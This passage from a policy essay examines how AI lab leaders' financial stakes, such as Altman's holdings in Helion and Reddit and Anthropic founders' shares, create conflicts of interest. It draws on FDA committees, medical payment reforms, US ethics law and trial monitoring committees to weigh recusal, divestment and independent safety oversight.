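| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 times | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that members who owned shares only in the maker were also more likely to vote in its favor. Ties to several companies may cancel out, or experts whom every company wants to hire may not depend on any one of them. People may also join a company's advisory board because they already believe in its drugs. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on voting mixed. Pham-Kanter's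 result deserves more weight than most, because an analysis that combines all ties could easily miss a bias among people tied to one company.

The finding that no result would have changed may understate the effect of conflicts. The FDA may already have removed the people with the worst conflicts, and the recount excludes the votes of the conflicted members who remained but not their influence on colleagues. Conflicts can also change the result of a close vote. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, outside their study, on three painkillers suspected of causing heart problems. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for everyone else. Without their votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

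A committee also dilutes one member's bias, while a chief executive who decides alone has no other votes to offset theirs. The FDA committees typically had about 13 voters. If 12 of them each approve half of all close calls, one biased voter approves 60%, and they all vote independently, the majority approves about 52%, compared with 60% for a chief executive with the same bias who decides alone.

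### Waivers, and experts who speak but do not vote

Excluding conflicted people can make a decision worse. When an FDA committee met to discuss the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

US law lets the FDA grant a waiver, which is formal permission to take part despite a known conflict. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* gives the two tests the agency applied. The interest must not be large enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work, and the need for that person must outweigh the conflict. Under the rules in force in 2006, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. By comparison, Altman's Helion stake was worth about 41% of his estimated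 fortune at the end of 2025.

Before 2002, officials typically announced at meetings that someone had a waiver but gave no details. When a lab's board grants a waiver, it should write down how large the person's financial interest is, why nobody else can do the work, and exactly what the waiver allows.

Boards may be too quick to conclude that only the conflicted person is qualified to decide. Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, which suggests that a determined search often works. It may be harder to find someone who understands a frontier model and owns no shares in its maker, but many people without a stake in a fusion company can judge a power contract.

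Some medical guideline panels let experts with conflicts present evidence and answer questions but not vote. This keeps their knowledge available, though excluding their votes doesn't always make the panel less favorable to a drug. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* examined the panel for a Japanese gout guideline. On one question, all eight members with conflicts opposed drug treatment, as did 16 of the 18 members without conflicts. Removing the eight votes would have made the panel slightly more favorable to the drug, although a difference of two votes could easily be due to chance.

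People who speak but don't vote may still influence a decision. Gentilini and colleagues report that members of the public with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony at FDA meetings. Drug companies had flown some of them in, so the money may not have changed anyone's opinion. The figures also don't show that the testimony swayed a vote. But the study of blood thinners found that doctors follow colleagues who have taken fees, and a chief executive presumably has more influence over staff than a doctor has over a colleague.

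### How to run a recusal

The person with the conflict should declare it before anyone at the lab talks to the other company. If the deal is his own idea, he should send it to an independent director in one written note that states the size of his stake, and then take no further part. The declaration should include interests he has recently given up. The FDA's disclosure form covered consulting and speaking work from the previous 12 months, but older ties can go unreported. Hayes's *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* cites an analysis of 385 meetings held after Congress tightened the rules in 2007. Few voters had a current conflict, but at 27% of the meetings at least one had a past financial tie.

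A recused leader has to leave the discussion as well as the vote, because by the time directors vote on a large contract, staff have usually chosen the supplier and settled most of the terms. If the directors need facts from him, he can answer written questions before they begin to weigh the options. He should also stop talking to the other company and its investors about the deal. The FDA recused one adviser for inventing a competing product, but he disclosed his interest and addressed the committee from the public floor at the same meeting.

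Whoever replaces a recused chief executive must not report to him. A finance chief whose pay the chief executive sets knows which answer he would like. An independent director can lead the negotiation instead, with staff who report to her on that deal. The lab must also check the replacement's own investments, since people who seem neutral may escape scrutiny. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has worried less about the public's representatives on its committees, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund.

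The lab should record when the recused person declared the interest, what he had already said or done about the deal, which meetings he missed and who decided. Such records are often incomplete. Lurie and colleagues found a stated reason for only four of 22 recusals.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Since Delaware amended its law in March 2025, a deal in which a director or officer has an interest is safe from most shareholder lawsuits if the board follows certain steps. Every director on the deciding board or committee must know the important facts, including any part the interested director or officer played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most directors have an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested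 directors must approve or recommend the deal.

Alternatively, shareholders with no interest in the deal can approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote, or the company can show that the deal was fair.

The law requires less than a sound recusal would. A conflicted director doesn't have to leave the room, and he may negotiate the whole contract if the other directors know that he did. The law also protects shareholders, so a board could follow it perfectly and still neglect the public's safety. But the duty to tell the board who started a deal is useful, because both of Altman's best-known cases become difficult on that question.

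### Altman and Helion

Altman became chairman of Helion's board in 2015 and invested $375 million in the company in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, Reuters reported. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

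Altman later proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a new funding round for Helion, according to the *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Business Today summarizes. Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On paper, his stake would have risen from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion.

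Altman had no part in the formal decision, but the proposal made some employees uneasy. Staff who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work. A recusal is supposed to let people criticize a deal freely, but some of them avoided an internal chat channel about this one because they feared their messages would end up in court. A private way to raise concerns with an independent director might have helped.

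OpenAI declined to invest but separately obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion cited that contract to prospective investors. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal. This ended his duties to Helion, but he kept his shares. He told the court that he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details, and that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion.

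In June Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). If Altman sold nothing, his stake was then worth about $4.6 billion. Nobody outside the deal can say how much of the increase came from OpenAI's contract. Helion had also announced progress with its test machine, and data centers' demand for electricity was rising fast. By September the round had grown to $500 million, despite doubts about whether Helion would deliver power to Microsoft on time (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

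In his defense, Altman says he fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial. Helion also says he recused himself. OpenAI's refusal to invest supports his defense, since the proposal came from its own chief executive and would have made him billions of dollars richer.

His critics reply that he recused himself too late. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what the recusal covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. That leaves out suggesting or recommending the deal. Altman also asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Recusal inside OpenAI does not prevent such a request, and SoftBank had an obvious reason to please him. In May, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC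 to scrutinize OpenAI's documents, saying Altman's conduct raised "serious legal questions".

### Altman and Reddit

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for access to Reddit's posts, in a deal worth $200 million according to GeekWire. Three months earlier, Robison (2024) had reported in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* that Altman was Reddit's third-largest shareholder. OpenAI (2024) disclosed in its announcement that he owned shares and said the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors".

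Two years later, Altman testified that he had taken part in the negotiations, though most readers would conclude that he had stayed out of them. He said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to join because he knew the most about the matter. The board kept final approval, and other people were in the room with him. He called this a "standard corporate recusal". Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" and accused him of leading the talks.

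The two accounts can both be true, because the chief operating officer could have led a negotiation that Altman joined. But an executive who negotiates a deal has not withdrawn from it. The arrangement was closer to a waiver, and the board's reason resembles the FDA's second test, that the need for the person outweighs the conflict. Altman probably could not have passed the first test, because his shares were worth several thousand times the FDA's $100,000 limit.

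News of the deal pushed Reddit's shares up 11% in after-hours trading and brought Altman's stake to around $750 million, according to TechSpot. His paper gain that evening was about $75 million, while his proportional share of the $200 million contract would have been less than $18 million. He therefore had more to gain from the announcement of a deal than from a high price. Final board approval is a weak safeguard against such an interest, because directors usually see only the finished contract, not the alternatives the negotiators dropped.

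### What the record settles

| Step | Helion | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the interest | Altman says he disclosed it fully; no dated declaration is public | Disclosed in the announcement; no earlier declaration is public |
| Staying out of the discussion | No: he asked the board to explore a deal and vouched for it | No: he took part in the negotiations |
| Staying out of the approval | Yes, by his account | Yes, by his account and OpenAI's |
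| Independent replacement | Not public | The chief operating officer, who worked under Altman; the board gave final approval |

The entries on staying out of the discussion are the best supported because they come from Altman's own testimony, while the account of the $500 million proposal relies on the *Journal*'s reporting.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had acted properly, because the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May for being filed too late and did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026). No public evidence shows that OpenAI overpaid Reddit, or that it would have rejected Helion's power contract if someone else had suggested it. Bids from other suppliers and notes of who first proposed each term would be much better evidence on both points than more testimony about motives.

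### When a conflict covers too much of the job

Recusal works best when an investment affects only a few decisions. A chief executive who owns part of a payments company can step aside once, when the lab chooses a payments provider, and otherwise do the job as usual.

Recusal is already harder in the case of Helion. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and compute. A contract with a rival power company also affects Helion, because OpenAI may then need less of Helion's electricity. The FDA counts a tie to a competitor as a conflict for the same reason. If Altman recused himself from every decision that could help or hurt Helion, OpenAI would need someone else to run much of its energy buying. If he recused himself only from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, he could still favor it by delaying contracts with its rivals.

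A leader who owns a stake in the lab has a financial interest in nearly everything she decides. Suppose a chief executive with $14 billion in shares recuses herself from the final decision to release a model. Declaring the interest is easy because everybody knows about it, but finding a replacement is hard because her deputies report to her and own shares too. At Anthropic, any of the other co-founders would have a stake of almost the same size. At OpenAI, if Brockman replaced Altman, the decision would go to someone with a stake of nearly $30 billion.

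Even if a disinterested replacement decided whether to release a model, the conflicted chief executive would have shaped that decision months earlier by setting the launch date, approving the testing budget, hiring the head of safety and telling investors what revenue to expect. The replacement would arrive in the last week, when a delay costs the most. Recusing the chief executive from those earlier choices as well would take away most of the job. A board that wants somebody else to decide on releases needs a standing arrangement, because it cannot treat every release as an exception.

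Sam Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, so a recusal rule based on shares would let him decide on a release but exclude Dario Amodei from the same decision at Anthropic. In September, Altman argued that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Recusal could not remove that pressure from the decision, because it comes from the company's need for money and any replacement would face it too.

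His control over OpenAI also limits recusal. He runs both the company and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself, he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." Staff who stand in for him on one decision still work for him afterward, so only the other directors can really take his place.

Some financial interests inside a lab are still narrow enough for recusal. An executive who earns a bonus only if a model launches by 30 June can stay out of any decision about moving that date. An executive with a large share sale planned for next week can stay out of deciding whether to announce a bad test result before or after the sale. Both would keep their other duties, and the lab could find substitutes who own shares but have no bonus or sale that depends on the decision.

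## Selling, donating or restructuring the stake

When an investment affects most of a leader's job, recusal doesn't work, so a lab has to remove the investment or change how it pays out. Medicine and the US government have tried both.

### The Stark law and its largest exception

The US Stark law bars doctors from referring Medicare patients to a business they partly own, though they may still own it. The law took effect for clinical laboratories in 1992, and since the mid-1990s it has also covered services such as advanced scans, according to Fierce Healthcare (2010). A forbidden referral breaks the law even if the patient needed the test, so nobody has to prove the doctor's motive.

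The most important exception lets doctors refer patients for services within their own practice. GAO found that doctors who began to self-refer in 2009 increased their MRI orders by 67%, from an average of 25.1 each in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010. Orders fell by about 7% among doctors who never self-referred and by about 3% among those who self-referred throughout. GAO estimated that self-referral led to 400,000 extra scans in 2010, which cost Medicare $109 million.

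Some of those scans may have helped patients. The figures come from doctors the law exempted, so they are better evidence of an exception's drawbacks than of the ban's effects. The American Medical Association, many of whose members profit from the exception, points out in *Medicare in-office ancillary services exception* that GAO did not suggest repealing it in any of its studies.

An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by banning contracts with companies its leaders partly own but exempting "strategic" suppliers. The exemption would cover the energy and chip deals where the conflict is worst.

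### The NIH rules of 2005

In February 2005, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, banned all its employees from consulting for drug and biotechnology companies and ordered several thousand of them to sell their shares in such companies. It did so after newspapers revealed that some NIH scientists had taken large consulting fees from drug companies.

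The order to sell caused an outcry. James Battey, who directed one of the NIH's institutes, said he would leave because the rule conflicted with managing his family's investments, but he stayed after the agency narrowed it in August. The agency kept the consulting ban but required only about 200 senior officials to sell, and they could keep up to $15,000 in any one company.

*Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies* (Zinner et al., 2010) later surveyed NIH scientists. Far fewer had ties to industry than before, and most thought the rules were too strict, but their research output had not measurably changed. The survey covered only current staff, not people who had left or never applied, so the rules may have hurt recruitment more than the results show. Still, the NIH kept most of its scientists by requiring only those with the most authority to sell their holdings. A lab could do the same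 by applying its strictest rules only to the few people who approve releases and large contracts.

### Limits on sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, many US teaching hospitals restricted visits from drug company salespeople. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere.

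Before the restrictions, a promoted drug averaged 19.3% of the prescriptions in its group. Its share then fell 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison doctors, or about 9% of its earlier level. Drugs that salespeople did not promote gained 0.84 points. Ian Larkin told Relias Media that no hospital kept salespeople out completely and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and other gifts.

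Enforcement seems to have mattered. Eleven hospitals restricted gifts, limited salespeople's access and set out how they would enforce the rules, and prescribing changed significantly at eight of them. The same was true of only one of the eight hospitals that lacked at least one of these measures. If the type of policy made no difference, a split that favorable to the stricter hospitals would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. However, hospitals that write thorough rules may also have doctors who are more willing to change.

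Staff also have to know the rules. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites interviews at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half of the clinical researchers could describe their institution's policy.

The restrictions may have had a drawback. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a review of earlier studies, found that places with limits on drug marketing adopted new medicines less often and more slowly. This hurts patients when the new drug is better, though it protects them if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

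### When Medicare cut the profit on chemotherapy

US cancer doctors buy many chemotherapy drugs themselves, give them to patients in their offices and then bill Medicare. Until 2005, Medicare often paid much more than the drugs cost. It then switched to paying the average sales price plus 6%, which cut the average profit margin from about 22% to 6%.

*How Medicare's Payment Cuts For Cancer Chemotherapy Drugs Changed Patterns Of Treatment* (Jacobson, Earle and colleagues, 2010) examined the records of more than 222,000 Medicare patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. The share who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5% to 18.9% after the cuts, although many people had feared that doctors would stop offering it.

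Doctors also changed drugs. The table covers patients who received chemotherapy within that first month.

| Drug | Medicare payment per monthly dose, before and after | Share of patients receiving it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Paclitaxel | $2,272 → $225 | 30.0% → 26.2% |
| Carboplatin | $1,845 → $930 | 55.9% → 53.7% |
| Docetaxel | $2,732 → $2,506 | 9.2% → 9.7% |
| Gemcitabine | $1,313 → $1,305 | 10.3% → 8.4% |
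| Etoposide | $111 → $11.40 | 21.3% → 20.5% |

Doctors still earned more from expensive drugs under the new formula, because 6% of a large price is more than 6% of a small one. An average doctor would make about $142 on a monthly dose of docetaxel and $13 on one of paclitaxel. But money does not explain every change, since use of gemcitabine fell even though Medicare paid almost the same for it as before.

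Two of the researchers, Mireille Jacobson and Joseph Newhouse, explained the overall increase in an essay for NIHCM, a health policy foundation. Chemotherapy provided so much of these doctors' income that when each treatment paid less, they gave more treatments to make up the loss. Any single drug provided much less of their income, so they moved away from the drugs whose profits had fallen most. Carboplatin complicates this explanation because it had just lost its patent and probably stayed unusually profitable for some months, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from patients who did not receive that drug.

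Jacobson, Chang and colleagues estimated in *Physician Agency and Patient Survival* that the extra treatment lengthened median life expectancy for lung cancer patients by about 18%. If that is right, the old margins had not led doctors to overtreat these patients, and the cut improved their care by accident.

After the payment cut, doctors' offices gave less chemotherapy to patients near death, as one would expect. Colla, Morden and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Payment Reform on Chemotherapy at the End of Life*, studied patients who had received chemotherapy in their last six months, when more of it often does little good. Before the cut, 18% of those treated in doctors' offices received it in their last two weeks. Afterward, that share was 3.5 percentage points lower. The share did not change significantly in hospital outpatient departments, where a doctor's income depended less on the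 drugs. Attitudes to care of the dying were changing in the same years, but that should have affected both settings.

A lab that changes its leaders' pay should work out how they would respond. A founder with $20 billion is unlikely to try to make up lost income, but a product manager might. If the lab halves the bonus she gets for each launch, she could push for twice as many launches to earn the same amount.

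### What the US government asks of its officials

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for federal officials to take a substantial part in a particular matter that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Prosecutors do not have to show that the financial interest changed the decision. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five for a willful violation. The law exempts the president and vice president, and regulations exempt small holdings, such as $15,000 or less in a listed company.

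An official with a larger holding can stay out of the matter, obtain a waiver or sell. Selling could mean a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials defer the tax. The official obtains a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics, then sells, and within 60 days puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. The tax is due when the official sells those investments. Henry Paulson used this rule in 2006, when he left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury secretary and sold roughly $500 million of the bank's shares.

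Lab leaders do not qualify for the tax deferral. A California founder who sold $20 billion of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $4.8 billion in federal tax and up to $2.7 billion in state tax. Congress could extend the deferral to leaders of frontier labs. This would give a tax break to some of the richest people in the world, but it might be a cheap way for the public to remove a conflict of interest that affects everyone.

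Politicians often propose a blind trust instead, in which an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what the trust holds. This does little at first, because the owner knows what he put in. For this reason, federal rules treat an official as having a conflict over each original asset until the trustee reports selling it or its value falls below $1,000.

### Selling a founder's shares

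Only a complete sale ends a founder's financial interest in the share price, and Anthropic's co-founders cannot make one now. When a company goes public, its insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for a period. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the co-founders' restriction lasts up to 365 days from 18 November, though they may sell some shares after about 180 days.

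A quick sale would also flood the market. The seven held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, while the listing itself, the largest ever, sold 980 million. They would have to sell over several years and would want the price to stay high until the last sale. Fixing the dates and amounts in advance would at least stop a founder from timing a sale around a test result.

The controlling vote at Anthropic belongs to a separate company that the founders own jointly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder can stay in that company, and help decide how it votes, by keeping just 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. The argument founders sometimes make, that they must keep their shares to protect the company's mission from other investors, is therefore weak at Anthropic. If they parted with the other 98%,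 the remaining 2% would be worth roughly $400 million, so the conflict would be much smaller but would not disappear.

The main drawback of selling is that the founder then has less to lose from an accident, although a founder who sells everything before a release decision also has no financial gain to expect from a reckless launch. The worst time to sell would be just after a launch, before any harm could appear.

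### Giving the shares to a trustee

A blind trust could not hide that Dario Amodei's stake is in Anthropic, since everybody knows he co-founded the company. The trustee's sales would probably become public too, because securities law generally requires executives to report trades by a trust that benefits them. Letting a trustee decide when to sell would still prevent a founder from timing the sales. But until the trustee sold, the founder would still gain from a rising share price.

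Trustees are more useful for outside holdings. If an executive owns small stakes in many listed technology companies, a trustee can sell them and buy others without telling the executive. This is much harder with a stake like Altman's in Helion, because Helion's shares are not publicly traded and he would hear about a sale of that size.

### Making leaders hold shares for longer

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) studied how chief executives act in quarters when more of their shares vest and can be sold. Boards had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. In those quarters, companies increased research and capital spending by less and were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Some of the forgone spending may have been wasteful, but the timing suggests that executives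 were supporting the share price around the time they could sell.

Safety research is easy to cut because it costs money now and its benefits come later. Labs may be less likely to cut compute if investors see spending on it as a sign of growth.

For Anthropic, the important dates are when people can first sell their shares. Canelakes reports that most holders other than the founders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, or less if first-quarter results come out sooner. Many employees who test models or write risk reports will then be able to sell most of their shares for the first time. The board could avoid scheduling a close decision about whether to release a model in the weeks before that date, or ask people with no shares to review the decision.

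A lab could also require leaders to keep most of their shares until several years after they leave. That would stop them from selling those shares before a slow-moving harm appears. But leaders would have to keep nearly all their wealth in one company, and some would demand more pay in return. A longer holding period also does nothing about harm to outsiders that never affects the share price.

The type of award matters as well as its length. A stock option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 and has an even chance of going to $150 or $50, its owner gains nothing on average. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, an average gain of $25, so options can make a gamble attractive.

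*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that, among companies whose products the FDA regulates, those that paid their chief executives more in options had more product recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder, and companies that wanted bold leaders may have chosen both the options and the risks. The finding is still a reason to pay a lab's executives who aren't founders in shares rather than options.

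Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder's holding includes about 2.2 million options, which make up less than 1% of it. Ordinary employees together have far more options. Old options with a very low purchase price behave almost like shares, so a lab should worry most about new ones.

### Bonuses for safety and clawbacks after harm

A safety bonus is a weak incentive next to a founder's stake. For a founder with $27 billion in shares, a $10 million bonus is worth less than a 0.04% change in the share price. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, faced a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. After serious security failures, he asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year and received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what it would otherwise have been. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

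Bonuses may work better for managers with less stock, but the lab has to choose what to measure. People may report fewer incidents if the lab pays for a low number of reports, or report trivial problems if it pays for finding them. A safer measure would be whether testers got the time and compute the plan promised, as judged by someone outside the management team.

A clawback lets a company take back pay after something goes wrong. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay if they later correct the accounts used to set it, but not after a safety accident. British regulators went further with banks in 2015, requiring bonus contracts to allow recovery for at least seven years.

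In the earlier example of a release that might cause a wave of fraud, the leader gained $280 million from the launch and lost only $140 million if the fraud happened. For her to call off the launch at the same risk of fraud as society would, about 10%, she would also have to forfeit about $2.8 billion, a fifth of her stake, if the fraud happened.

Recovering such a sum would be difficult. A founder's original shares are property, not pay, so an ordinary clawback would not cover them unless she agreed. She may also have spent the money or given it away. The lab could prevent this by keeping some of her shares in an account she cannot access for five or ten years.

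The threat of a clawback worth billions could also tempt a leader to hide an accident. A contract could reduce that temptation by taking back less from leaders who report a problem promptly. It should also let people who do not work for the leader determine fault. Even then, a clawback is useful only if the company and the courts survive the harm.

### What the Anthropic pledge changes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the listing price. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His stated aim was therefore to spread the wealth from AI, not to manage a conflict of interest, though the pledge may do both.

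The pledge is not binding. Canelakes quotes the prospectus as calling the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many donors probably do mean such promises when they make them. Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable accounts, about 2% of the total the prospectus lists for him.

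A founder who kept the promise in full would still have a fifth of her original stake, worth about $4 billion at the listing price. The smaller stake would weaken her temptation to release early, but it would not lower the highest level of risk at which she would still expect to profit from a release.

A donor may also want the share price to rise for the sake of the charities. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it adds shares when employees donate theirs. TechCrunch estimated that these commitments and the employees' gifts were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and Canelakes calculates about $136 billion at $83. Each dollar on the share price therefore adds about $1.6 billion to their value, and about $1.3 billion to the value of the founders' pledge. A delay that lowered the price by $5 would appear to cost charities nearly $15 billion.

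Wanting to raise money for charity is a better motive than greed, but it could be harder to resist. A founder might feel ashamed of rushing a safety test to buy a yacht, but proud of launching a product that pays for malaria treatment. She would have to remember that an accident could harm the same people she wants to help.

Anthropic's board may also give the Public Benefit Fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the share price above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would put the first trigger at $124.50. On 4 December the shares reached $124.17. At the trigger price, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. The board does not have to add the shares, and Anthropic has not yet published details such as how long the price must stay above the trigger. Until it does, directors should be careful about approving a launch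 while the price is just below a trigger.

Transferring a stake does more to reduce a personal conflict of interest than pledging to donate it. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it or whether it still holds the shares. If it does, the nonprofit has an institutional conflict of interest.

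A pledge to donate shares would reduce a founder's conflict of interest most if she gave them irrevocably to a charity she does not control, and the charity sold them on a fixed schedule. She would also need to give up the right to vote the shares. Amodei has kept the voting rights to the shares he has given so far.

### Altman's regret

Sam Altman never took direct equity in OpenAI, so his position is close to that of a leader who has sold an entire stake. He said on the *All-In* podcast in 2024 that he had no equity because most of OpenAI's directors had to have no financial interest in the company, and he was a director. A year earlier, he had told the US Senate that he did the job because he loved it.

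Altman now thinks having no equity was a mistake. In an interview published in October 2026, he called it "this big trust-destroying thing", Dina reported. He said most people do not think about the world that way. He said money used to motivate him strongly, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", then spoke of having the most interesting and important job in the world and of leaving a mark.

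Altman is probably right that people distrust a chief executive whose motive they cannot see, and a large stake in the company would give him an obvious reason to want it to succeed. But some of the distrust has a simpler explanation. People who learned later about his stakes in OpenAI's business partners had reason to feel misled, even though his statement about equity was true.

His regret is also an argument for giving him shares. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for him, though he denied any plan for a giant one. At the company's $852 billion valuation, 7% would be worth about $60 billion. A stake might make his motives easier to understand, but it would also give him a financial interest in every release. A lab should not assume that a leader's judgment is less biased because people trust the leader more.

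Having no equity removes an important financial incentive to launch early. If OpenAI's value rises by 2% after an early launch, Altman gains almost nothing directly, while Brockman gains about $600 million. But Altman's ambition, his public reputation for winning, and OpenAI's need to raise money could still push him to launch early. He would also lose almost nothing directly if an accident destroyed OpenAI, so fear of financial ruin does not restrain him.

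Having no equity in OpenAI worsens Sam Altman's conflict of interest in compute deals, because he would bear almost none of the cost if OpenAI overpaid Helion. Giving him enough OpenAI stock to cancel that incentive would create a larger conflict of interest in decisions about model releases, so selling his Helion stake would be a much better solution.

Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $4.6 billion at the company's June valuation, nearly ten times what Helion raised from investors that month, so he would probably have to accept a steep discount or sell over several years. OpenAI's board could instead refuse to buy from Helion for as long as he owns any of it. OpenAI might lose a useful supplier, but the rule would work immediately and would not require buyers for his shares.

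## Giving safety decisions to people with no money at stake

A lab can also let its leaders keep their shares and permanently give safety decisions to people who own none. Medical researchers have long done something similar in large drug trials, where the company paying for the trial may lose a lot of money if the trial stops early.

### Committees that can advise stopping a drug trial

An independent data monitoring committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who check a clinical trial's results while it is running. In most such trials, neither the company nor the doctors treating the patients know who is getting the new drug. A separate statistician knows and gives the committee the results for each group. The committee then advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial.

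A drug company appoints the members of its trial's monitoring committee and pays their fees. FDA guidance from 2006 advises against choosing anyone with a large financial interest in the result, or any doctor enrolling patients in the trial. The company and the committee usually agree beforehand how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. If a committee checked a drug with no effect five times, applying the usual 5% standard each time, it would see an apparent effect at least once in about 14% of trials.

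In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of the same size. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug but stopped the trial as soon as the committee recommended it. Companies seem to follow most recommendations to stop a trial for safety reasons, though there is no complete count because the advice is usually confidential. A company that refused would have to defend its decision to regulators and ethics boards.

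These committees can also contradict a company, because they see the trial data themselves. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee warned officials that the company might have used outdated data, and within days AstraZeneca lowered its estimate to 76%.

A safety committee meant to be independent can still include someone with a financial interest. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes one case. The committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw nearly twice as many deaths and serious heart problems among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, but let the trial continue. The chair's family owned about $70,000 of Merck shares, and he agreed to a consulting contract with Merck shortly before the trial ended. The decision had an innocent explanation,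 since the older drug might have been protecting the heart, and nobody showed that money affected the decision.

A monitoring committee knows more about the results than the company does, but the people overseeing an AI lab normally know less than the lab does, because its employees run the tests and decide what to show them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and both asked for safety commitments in return. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. This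 rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation.

The agreement also gives the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the right to approve or reject the company's safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

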